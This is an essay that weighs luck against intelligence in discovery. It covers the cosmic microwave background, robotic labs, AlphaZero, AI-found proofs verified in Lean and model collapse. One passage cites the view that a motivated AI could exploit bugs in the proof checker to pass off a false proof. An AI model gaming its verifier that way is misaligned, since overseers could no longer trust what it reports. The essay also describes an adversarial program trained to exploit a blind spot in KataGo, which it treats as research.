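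The usual method of radio astronomy would have missed the glow. Astronomers normally point the antenna at a source, then at empty sky beside it, and subtract the second reading from the first. This removes noise from the ground, the air and the receiver, but also any glow that is the same everywhere. One theorist asked an observatory director whether such a glow could be measured, and the director said no, because no part of the sky would be free of it for comparison.

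Even so, several people already had evidence of the radiation in their data. In 1941 Andrew McKellar used starlight that had passed through thin gas in space to calculate that cyanogen molecules there were kept at 2.3 K, but he added that the figure had "only a very restricted meaning". The molecules were kept at that temperature by the leftover radiation that Gamow's theory explained. In 1950 Fred Hoyle, who favoured the steady-state theory, used McKellar's figure against Gamow's theory, objecting that the theory implied a much higher temperature.

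In 1946 Robert Dicke built a simple microwave receiver to study water vapour in the air, and reported that any background radiation must be below 20 K. *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) reports that David Wilkinson, later a colleague of Dicke's, thought this equipment could have detected the cosmic microwave background. In 1961 Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, reported 3.3 K more noise in a satellite receiver than he could account for. An earlier group there had found a similar excess and had explained it away by assuming that two components were noisier than they believed.

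Two Soviet physicists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, came closest to connecting the prediction with a measurement. In 1964 they worked out that the radiation should exist and suggested looking for it in Ohm's measurements, as NASA's *Big Hiss Missed by Others* recounts. But they misread his paper and concluded that the radiation's temperature was near zero.

### The noise in the horn

Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson got access to Ohm's antenna in 1963, when Bell Laboratories no longer needed it for satellites. The antenna was a horn about six metres across at its opening, shaped to keep out radiation from the ground. They wanted to measure a faint halo of radio waves around the Milky Way at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. First they would take a reading at 7 centimetres, where they expected to measure zero because the halo is too weak to notice. In *Interview with Arno A. Penzias*,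 recorded by Woodruff Sullivan in 1974, Penzias compares himself and Wilson to a biologist who gives the control group a treatment and cures it of a worse disease.

Penzias built a reference source cooled by liquid helium, and Wilson built a switch that connected the receiver to either the reference or the antenna. Ohm had measured only the total noise, so any part of his system could have caused the excess. With the switch, Penzias and Wilson could tell that the excess came from the antenna or from something beyond it. Wilson gives the figures in his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978). The air should have contributed 2.3 K and the antenna and ground about 1 K, for a total of 3.3 K, but they measured about 7.5 K.

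Penzias and Wilson spent most of a year trying to eliminate the excess noise. They pointed the horn at New York City and found that the noise was not man-made. The galaxy could account for only about 0.02 K. Noise from particles left by a 1962 nuclear test should have faded over the year, and noise from a source in the solar system should have shifted as the Earth moved, but the excess did neither. A pair of pigeons had been roosting in the horn and had coated the inside with droppings, but removing the birds, cleaning the horn and taping its joints lowered the reading only slightly. The final excess was 3.5 K, give or take 1 K.

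Penzias was about to include the result in a paper on something else when he mentioned it to Bernard Burke, a radio astronomer at MIT. Burke had heard of work by James Peebles, a young physicist in Dicke's group at Princeton. Dicke suspected that the universe expands and collapses in cycles, and that each collapse gets hot enough to break heavy elements back into hydrogen. He had asked whether some of the heat would still be detectable. Peebles calculated a temperature of about 10 K, and two colleagues, Peter Roll and David Wilkinson, were building a receiver to look for it. When Penzias phoned, Dicke hung up afterwards and said, "Boys, we've been scooped." The group had not known of the 1948 prediction, and Dicke seems to have forgotten his own 1946 limit.

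The two groups published side by side. Penzias and Wilson (1965) reported the noise and left the theory to Princeton. Dicke, Peebles and colleagues (1965), in *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation*, explained it as heat from the early universe. The discovery supported a hot beginning, but the low temperature counted against the theory that had led Dicke to look for this radiation, in which the universe repeatedly expands and collapses. The Princeton group calculated that a universe with enough matter to collapse again should be warmer than 30 K, unless some unknown field had sped up its early expansion.

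A reading at one wavelength could not show that the noise was leftover heat. Heat radiation has a characteristic spectrum, so measurements at every wavelength should give the same temperature. By mid-1966 astronomers had measured about 3 K at wavelengths from 21 centimetres down to 2.6 millimetres, using McKellar's cyanogen for the shortest. No known radio source gives the same temperature across that range.

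### What the accident saved

Roll and Wilkinson made their own measurement, 3.0 ± 0.5 K, in December 1965. If they would have succeeded without help from Bell Laboratories, the accident there brought the discovery forward by only about a year. Oliver thinks they might have failed without Bell's technical contributions. Penzias also pointed out that the 10 K Roll and Wilkinson expected is much easier to measure than 3 K. Either way, the measurement required a very good receiver, and Bell had been improving its receivers for years to communicate with satellites.

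The missed connections delayed the discovery by far more time than the accident saved. By 1950 the prediction, McKellar's figure and a description of Dicke's receiver were all in print, fifteen years before anyone put them together. This favours the reply to Kruel, since a machine that had read everything might have noticed the connection. But Hoyle compared two of the three and drew the wrong conclusion, and the Soviet physicists found the right paper and misread it.

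The scientists' memories failed them as well as their imaginations. About three years before the discovery, Penzias had told a colleague that radiation in space might be at about 2 K, citing both the cyanogen and the unexplained noise at Bell. He had forgotten this by the time he was clearing pigeons out of the antenna. Herman refereed a draft by Peebles in 1965 and pointed out that his own 1953 paper had covered much of the same ground, but he did not mention his prediction of 5 K. A machine with a perfect memory would have had an easy advantage here, but it would still have needed someone to cool a receiver and point it at the sky.

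### What luck means

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the best-known argument for Kruel's side in a 1960 paper on "blind variation and selective retention". He argued that all new knowledge comes from a process that produces variations, then selects and keeps some of them. A variation is blind if being right does not make it more likely to occur. Variations can be blind without being random, as when a burglar tries the combinations of a four-digit lock in order, which takes about 5,000 tries on average.

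Suppose the burglar guesses that the owner used a birth year from the last century. That leaves a hundred combinations, and the average falls to about fifty tries. This burglar needs a hundredth of the luck, even if, as Campbell would say, the search among those hundred is still blind and the burglar's knowledge of how people choose combinations came from somebody's earlier blind trials. Campbell's theory supports Kruel's claim that intelligence and evolution both need luck, but it doesn't show that they need similar amounts.

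Evolution also can't favor a mutation now because it might be useful in ten thousand generations. Penzias and Wilson held on to a seemingly useless measurement for a year because they knew what it should have been. Ohm only needed to know how noisy his receiver was, so he recorded the excess noise and moved on.

Kruel's more interesting suggestion, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, is that the brain's noisiness may help people find unknown unknowns by distracting them from the evidence they are following. For example, Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars, a kind of rapidly spinning star, because she kept returning to an odd smudge on her charts while her supervisor wanted her to finish her dissertation. But Penzias and Wilson succeeded by refusing to be distracted from a discrepancy of a few degrees.

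In 2018, Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy, sorted lucky discoveries into four types. He based the types on whether the researchers had a definite target and what kind of problem the discovery solved.

| Type | The search | What it solved | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Had a target | A different problem | The microwave background |
| Mertonian | Had a target | The intended problem, by an unexpected route | Vulcanised rubber, after Charles Goodyear spilled a mixture on a hot stove |
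| Bushian | Had no target | A problem people already had | X-rays, which surgeons soon used to find bullets |
| Stephanian | Had no target | A problem that arose later | Liquid crystals, described in 1888 and used in screens from about 1970 |

Yaqub also lists four ways such discoveries come about. A theory can make an odd result stand out, an observer can be well placed to notice it, a mistake can produce something useful, or a contact can bring the result to someone who understands it. Three of these apply to the microwave background. The reading was odd because the expected value was 3.3 K, good equipment and stubbornness kept it from being explained away, and Burke knew about the work at Princeton. Only Burke's part was really chance, and a good search engine could have made the same connection.

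Preparation can help people benefit from chance, as Louis Pasteur remarked, but it can also make them overlook things. In 1968 an American observatory turned down a proposal to search for radio signals from water in space because, according to theory, they would be too weak to detect. Another group soon found very strong ones with an antenna only six metres across. Kellermann and colleagues describe many such cases in radio astronomy, but they chose surprising discoveries because they were arguing for telescopes that allow for them. They do not count the planned searches that worked or the aimless ones that found nothing, so their list can't show how much discovery depends on luck.

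### Measuring what nobody has seen

For some kinds of search, a simple count can do better than a list of stories. I. J. Good, who later wrote about the intelligence explosion, published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N,

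where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose a biologist has identified 1,000 beetles from a trap, and 40 species have turned up only once. The chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is about 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because any of the 1,000 beetles could equally well have arrived last, and the last beetle would have been a new species only if no other beetle in the trap shared its species, which is true of 40 of them.

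Suppose each beetle has a probability pᵢ of belonging to species i. The expected number of species seen exactly once is the sum of Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1) over all species. Dividing by N leaves the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), which is the chance that one beetle belongs to a species missing from the other 999. The biologist doesn't need to know any of the pᵢ, or how many species there are.

The 4% might consist of 40 unseen species that each make up a thousandth of the beetles, or 40,000 that each make up a millionth. The number of species seen twice helps to distinguish these cases, because it would be around 20 in the first and close to zero in the second. If it is 20, the estimate of 4% is accurate to within about two percentage points. The estimate doesn't measure whether the new species will be important.

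So Kruel is partly wrong that searchers can't know how far off the next unknown unknown is. But the method works only while the sampling stays the same. If the biologist moves the trap to another forest, the 4% no longer applies. Some of the largest discoveries come from changing how the sampling is done. For three centuries after Galileo, astronomers sampled the sky almost entirely with visible light, and they could not have predicted from a count of rare stars what a radio antenna would find.

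The observer also has to recognise a new kind when it turns up. The object 3C 273 looked like an ordinary, fairly bright star until 1963, when Maarten Schmidt measured its spectrum and found that it was a quasar, an extremely bright source far outside our galaxy. McKellar and Ohm had both observed the microwave background, but McKellar recorded it as a fact about molecules and Ohm recorded it as noise in a receiver, so a Good-Turing count made from their notebooks would have missed it.

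### Laboratories that buy more draws

If chance discoveries depend on how many things are examined, a machine can make more of them by examining more. Someone who examines five beetles a day, each with a 4% chance of being a new species, will wait about five days to find one. A machine that examines 500 a day should find somewhat under twenty on the first day, since the chance of finding another new species falls with each one found.

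The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried this with solid materials in 2023. Its researchers chose compounds that they believed nobody had made and that should be stable according to computer calculations. A model trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, baked them and took X-ray measurements, and another model identified the product. If less than half of it was the target compound, another program suggested a different recipe.

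In 17 days the A-Lab ran 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and the team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds. For 35 of the 41, a recipe based on the existing literature was enough.

Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the results and argued in 2024 that none of the materials was new. The calculations had assumed that different metal atoms would sit in a regular pattern, but in real crystals they often swap places at random, and the two arrangements are easy to confuse in an X-ray measurement. They concluded that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. The robots had made samples quickly enough, but the software was not good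 at recognising whether a material was new.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks avoided that problem in a project they reported in February 2026. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, a process that mixes the working parts of broken-up cells with DNA, salts and a source of energy. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots made them. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield from the brightness.

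Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, a number nobody would have tried by hand. Once OpenAI had given GPT-5 a web browser and relevant papers, GPT-5 took three rounds to beat the best published result. The cost fell 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram, which is a real improvement to a process that many researchers had already worked on.

Both laboratories were used to answer questions that people had already asked. The A-Lab was given a list of targets, and GPT-5 was told to reduce a cost. A strange glow in one of the tubes would have counted as a high yield or a faulty reading unless somebody had told the system to investigate oddities. Ohm was in a similar position, because he had a number to improve and little reason to ask where an extra 3 K came from.

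The robots could test thousands of mixtures side by side, but GPT-5 could use the results to revise its designs only after each round finished, so six rounds allowed only five revisions. People still had to prepare the chemicals, load the machines and improve the laboratory procedures. The result also covers only one protein, and finding out whether the cheap mixture works for an antibody would require using it to make the antibody.

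## Go, chess and mathematical proof: where the rules supply the feedback

Ginkgo's robots gave GPT-5 six rounds of results to learn from. In 2017, a DeepMind chess program got the results of about 1,400 games every second. It played both sides of every game, and the rules of chess determined who had won, so it never had to wait for anything outside the computer.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel asked why no program had taught itself chess. The question was fair in 2011, when the best chess programs judged positions by formulas that people had written and tuned. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind answered it with two programs, AlphaGo Zero and then AlphaZero.

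### How a program learns from its own games

AlphaGo Zero starts with an untrained neural network. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). At first both are random. The program improves them by repeating four steps.

1. Before each move, it explores 1,600 lines of play from the current position. Each exploration follows promising moves until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined. The network's forecast for that position then goes into the average score of every move that led there.
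2. The program plays a move, favouring those it explored most.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probability for each move comes closer to that move's share of the explorations, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.

At every point in an exploration, the program takes the move a with the highest value of

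Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average score of move a so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is how often the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. The second term starts out large for moves the network favours and shrinks each time the program tries them, so the program soon turns to other moves when one keeps scoring badly.

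Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 5%. The search finds that the first move loses a large group of stones a few moves later, and 1,000 of the 1,600 explorations go to the second move instead. Training then pushes the network's probability for the second move towards 1,000/1,600, or 62.5%. Next time, the network will favour that move before any search, so the search can look further ahead.

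The search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its rating was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when its network played alone. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.

Silver and colleagues also added noise to the program, which Kruel thinks is useful in brains. During training, a quarter of the weight given to each possible first move comes from random numbers, so the program sometimes explores moves that its network rates as bad. Most of these experiments fail, but each takes only a fraction of a second.

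| Program | Games against itself | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish: 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo: 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |

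AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Both first learned from human games. Stockfish and Elmo were among the strongest programs at chess and shogi. Critics objected that Stockfish had played AlphaZero with too little memory and no library of openings, so DeepMind ran a longer match under better conditions. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

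### Why it worked, and why it levelled off

AlphaZero is a small case of recursive self-improvement. A better network improved the search, and the better search produced better games to train the network on. Kruel had doubted that intelligence could be effectively applied to itself at all, but AlphaZero shows that it can.

Self-play worked partly because the program had a perfect simulator. A simulated chess game follows exactly the same rules as a real one, whereas a simulated cell only approximates a real cell. Every game also had a definite result, so a loss would eventually expose a mistaken forecast if the program kept playing into the same kind of position. The training took a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of its own AI chips to play the training games for AlphaZero, and a single chip would have needed about five years for the chess games alone.

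AlphaZero's improvement did not speed up, though. It passed Stockfish after about four hours of training and gained much less in the remaining five. People had fixed the size of the network, the training method and the number of chips, and the program could change only the numbers inside the network. A chess program also has less left to gain as it gets stronger, since most experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. But AlphaZero had not reached that limit, since the versions of Stockfish released after its developers added a small neural network in 2020 are almost certainly stronger than the AlphaZero of 2017.

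Even after millions of games against itself, a program can have a weakness it hasn't found. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. It won more than 97% of its games, mostly by letting KataGo surround its stones in a ring and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo failed to notice. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo too. The rules had given correct feedback on every game KataGo had played, but almost none of those games had contained this attack. KataGo could have discovered the weakness by playing itself, but it was exposed only by an opponent trained with a different aim.

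### What Lean checks

In mathematics the axioms determine whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of chess determine who has won. But a chess position has about 35 legal moves, while a mathematician can introduce a new definition at any point.

Definitions and intermediate results matter because they shorten the search. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps with two plausible choices at each. There are 2²⁰⁰ sequences to try, or about 10⁶⁰. Nine correct intermediate results, spaced evenly, would split the proof into ten stretches of 20 steps. Each stretch has about a million sequences, so the total falls to about ten million, though thinking of the nine results is the hard part.

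Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this check far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. The kernel also lets a prover test intermediate results one at a time, so an error shows up before anything else depends on it.

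Lean does not check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people meant. A definition might be subtly wrong, or an extra assumption might make the result trivial. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), notes that people still have to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. This takes much less work than reading the proof, since the statement may be a few lines long and the proof millions.

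Bugs in the kernel have also allowed proofs that 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws to prove something false. But he reports that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had not held up. AI models still produce convincing but wrong proofs, so their success in mathematics owes much to the verifier.

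### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. If every whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the error for primes up to n is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

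The logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below a given number. In every direct count beyond the smallest numbers, the estimate is a little too high, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first place where mathematicians know this happens is near 10³¹⁶, far beyond what anyone could reach by counting primes.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof's method derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler, related problem. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each of the points he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for ten of them, there are at most ten points.

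Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to being zero "many times over". Alpöge had found one in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards a similar one for the real problem. Claude then proposed producing this effect with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Counting primes up to X takes a chain of about √X lifts, so counting primes up to a million takes about a thousand. Theta lifts were decades old, and Alpöge had supplied the analogy with Stepanov, but Claude suggested the length of the chain, which astonished Alpöge. By the end, Claude was working with functions that Alpöge did not know well.

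Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician had guided it for months. That seems fair for this proof but weaker as a general claim about AI, because the next day Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture with Claude as its only named author.

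Alpöge published only Lean code, 17 million lines of it. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

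Understanding the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. Five days after the announcement, though, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length.

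### VP and VNP

The next conjecture that Claude proved concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, called the permanent and the determinant. Multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column, gives a product. The permanent is the sum of the products for every possible choice of numbers, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

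The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so one can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. This takes about 330,000 multiplications for a 100 by 100 table. The permanent has no such shortcut, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps for an n by n table, or around 10³⁰ for n = 100.

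In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. Both proofs work in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

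According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's result is that the permanent needs at least exp(k(ln n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant k. OpenAI's bound is a little weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. If k is 1, Anthropic's bound is n raised to the power (ln n)^(1/3). This exponent grows very slowly but without limit, which is all the conjecture requires. For a table with a million rows it is about 2.4, and it does not reach 10 until n has 435 digits. So the number of operations actually needed could still lie anywhere from barely more than a polynomial to 2ⁿ.

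As far as Aaronson could tell after a day, both proofs use a difficult kind of compression and finish with diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor made famous in 1891. Cantor showed that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits, because one can always write a new sequence that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second, and so on. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed for attacking this kind of question. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the work goes far beyond earlier techniques, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

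### Quantum shortcuts and exotic spheres

In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about formulas that take random bits as inputs, never multiply more than d of them together, and always give a value between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the value varies noticeably from one setting of the bits to another, some single bit must noticeably influence it, however many bits there are.

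They cared about this because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its data T times is a formula of this kind, with d at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and so on until the remaining bits hardly matter. If the conjecture holds, this takes only some fixed power of T readings, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

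The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by running its own research software on an internal Claude model. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof gives an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. It has a Lean certificate, and experts have already understood it and written an exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some years. An earlier proof, which he wrote about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

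In the most recent of these results, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture was that any space one can match continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without creases. The papers construct spaces for which this fails, and Lean has checked the main result. John Milnor had found such "exotic" spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody had known whether any existed in four.

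### Luck, data and new ideas

None of these proofs needed a new observation of the world. The models had learned from centuries of human mathematics, and nobody has built a system that reached results like these from the axioms alone. But that mathematics had been available to everyone for decades, so the missing part was thought, along with the computing power to do a lot of it. AlphaZero is a purer case of improvement by thinking alone because it had no human games to learn from.

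Multiplying two n by n tables takes about n³ steps by the usual method, and many experts were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recounts that OpenAI's model proved in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof corrected a belief that experts had shared for decades, and it required no new measurement.

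It is harder to tell how much luck was involved. The 372 results OpenAI released in October include only its successes. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was not among them, and Aaronson assumes that OpenAI had tried it. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP came out four hours apart, but this is weak evidence that any model of that strength could have found one, because a company that already has a proof can publish it as soon as a rival does. Some attempts probably succeed by chance. Because Lean rejects the failures, a lab can make a great many attempts, which is the same advantage AlphaZero had with its random moves.

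Kruel could reply that all of these were known unknowns. People had already asked every one of the questions, some of them more than a century ago. The methods are a better test of his claim, and the strongest example comes from October, when an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than today's standard method, unless P = NP. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked towards a proof. She found that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction unlike the codes specialists use. She also found the paper too badly written to read without an AI's help, and still suspected that a more natural proof exists.

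In mathematics a system can come up with ideas that nobody had framed and find out which of them work without outside data. Kruel's claim that novelty depends on "dumb luck" holds there only in the weak sense that a search may need many tries. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Lean can accept or reject a proof for good, but a test of a new AI is less definite because it covers only some of the tasks that people will give it.

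### When searching costs too much

Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. The question of whether a machine could do this became the problem of P versus NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP contains those whose answers it can check that quickly. The problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n lines is in NP, because a program like Lean can quickly check any proposed proof. If P and NP are different, as most specialists believe, some problems in NP have no fast method that works on every case.

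P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's conjecture, doesn't settle it. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains that the conjecture allows only addition and multiplication, while an ordinary computer can handle strings of bits in any way and so has more room for shortcuts. Aaronson puts the chance that P ≠ NP at 96% and now feels that a proof is not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, sees no good approach and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime.

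One reader of Kruel's post suggested that computational hardness might slow recursive self-improvement. Laying out a circuit involves versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Managing a computer's memory involves graph colouring, which asks for the fewest colours needed to give linked points different colours. Both problems are at least as hard as any in NP. If P ≠ NP in a strong sense, the reader argued, each improvement in hardware or software might be far harder than the last.

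The main reasons for doubt, which the reader also gave, are that P ≠ NP is about the worst case and that the cases engineers meet usually have structure. A compiler, for example, has to colour a graph to decide which values to keep in a processor's fastest memory. If the program is in a form that many compilers use, computers can always colour the graph quickly. Programs that check chip designs routinely solve logical puzzles with a million variables, though they can fail on random puzzles with fewer than a thousand.

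An engineer can also settle for less than the best answer. For points on a flat surface, fast methods can find a route within 1% of the shortest. This doesn't always work. One example is the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. That limit applies only to guarantees, and ordinary methods do much better on most real networks.

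A result about the limit can also mislead in the opposite direction. In October an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that solving a standard kind of logical puzzle takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm beats trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses (a number with 39,457 digits), which are too large for any computer to store.

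The exponent of 9/4 for multiplying tables is a firmer limit, because no amount of intelligence will find a method with a lower one. It matters to AI because such multiplications take up most of a neural network's computing time. But for tables with n = 10,000 rows, n³ is a thousand times n^(9/4), and today's AI chips mostly use the n³ method because the methods with much lower exponents have too much overhead. A clever designer might still recover some of that factor of a thousand.

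## A model trained on its own output

AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determined who had won. A language model can also write its own training material, in any quantity, but no rule determines whether an essay or a medical opinion is right. A model is in a closed loop when it learns from data that it generates and judges itself, without external feedback.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known study of such a loop in *Nature* in 2024. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) sets out a similar procedure step by step. Researchers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on passages that people wrote. They then have it complete passages from their openings. For the next generation, they train the original model on those completions instead of the human text, and they repeat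 the process for each later generation. The models get worse with each generation, and rare material disappears first. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse.

Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and each generation of a model learns only from a thousand sentences written by the one before. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later generation will mention it either. Larger samples delay the loss. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that the sample size must keep growing to prevent it, and in the simplest case must grow faster than the number of generations.

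All this assumes that researchers discard the human text with each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that researchers can keep it and add each generation's output to it. Mentions of the disease then stay in the training data, and each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so its chance errors matter less. Gerstgrasser's group found that this prevents the collapse. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, used a simplified model of language and found that collapse is unavoidable with purely synthetic text but avoidable if the amount of synthetic text stays below a limit.

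AI companies have no reason to delete their human text, so they can probably avoid this kind of collapse. But keeping old data only stops a model from getting worse.

### A perfect copy is no better than the original

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that a closed loop cannot make a model better by copying alone.

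Training normally penalises a language model for giving low probability to the text it learns from. If that text comes from an old model with probabilities Q, and the new model has probabilities R, the average penalty is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the uncertainty in the old model's output, which the new model can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old one's. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are the same. The penalty is therefore lowest when the new model is an exact copy of the old one.

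Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. On this output, a copy of the model has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. A better model, which gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%, has a penalty of 1.37 bits, so training on the output would push it back towards Sydney. A small sample might contain more Canberras than usual, but it is about as likely to contain more Sydneys.

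### Eight bits and a hidden rule

Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They listed 11,250 simple rules for producing a string of 0s and 1s, such as repeating a pattern or combining earlier bits to get the next one. They hid 48 of these rules, one at a time, from a program that had to work out which rule was producing the string. The program saw the first eight bits and searched the list for rules that fitted them. It then added one more bit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

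In the closed loop, the program's current best rule supplied the extra bit. In a second version, the true rule supplied a bit at a random position. In a third, the program chose the position where its leading candidate rules were most evenly divided, and the true rule supplied the bit there.

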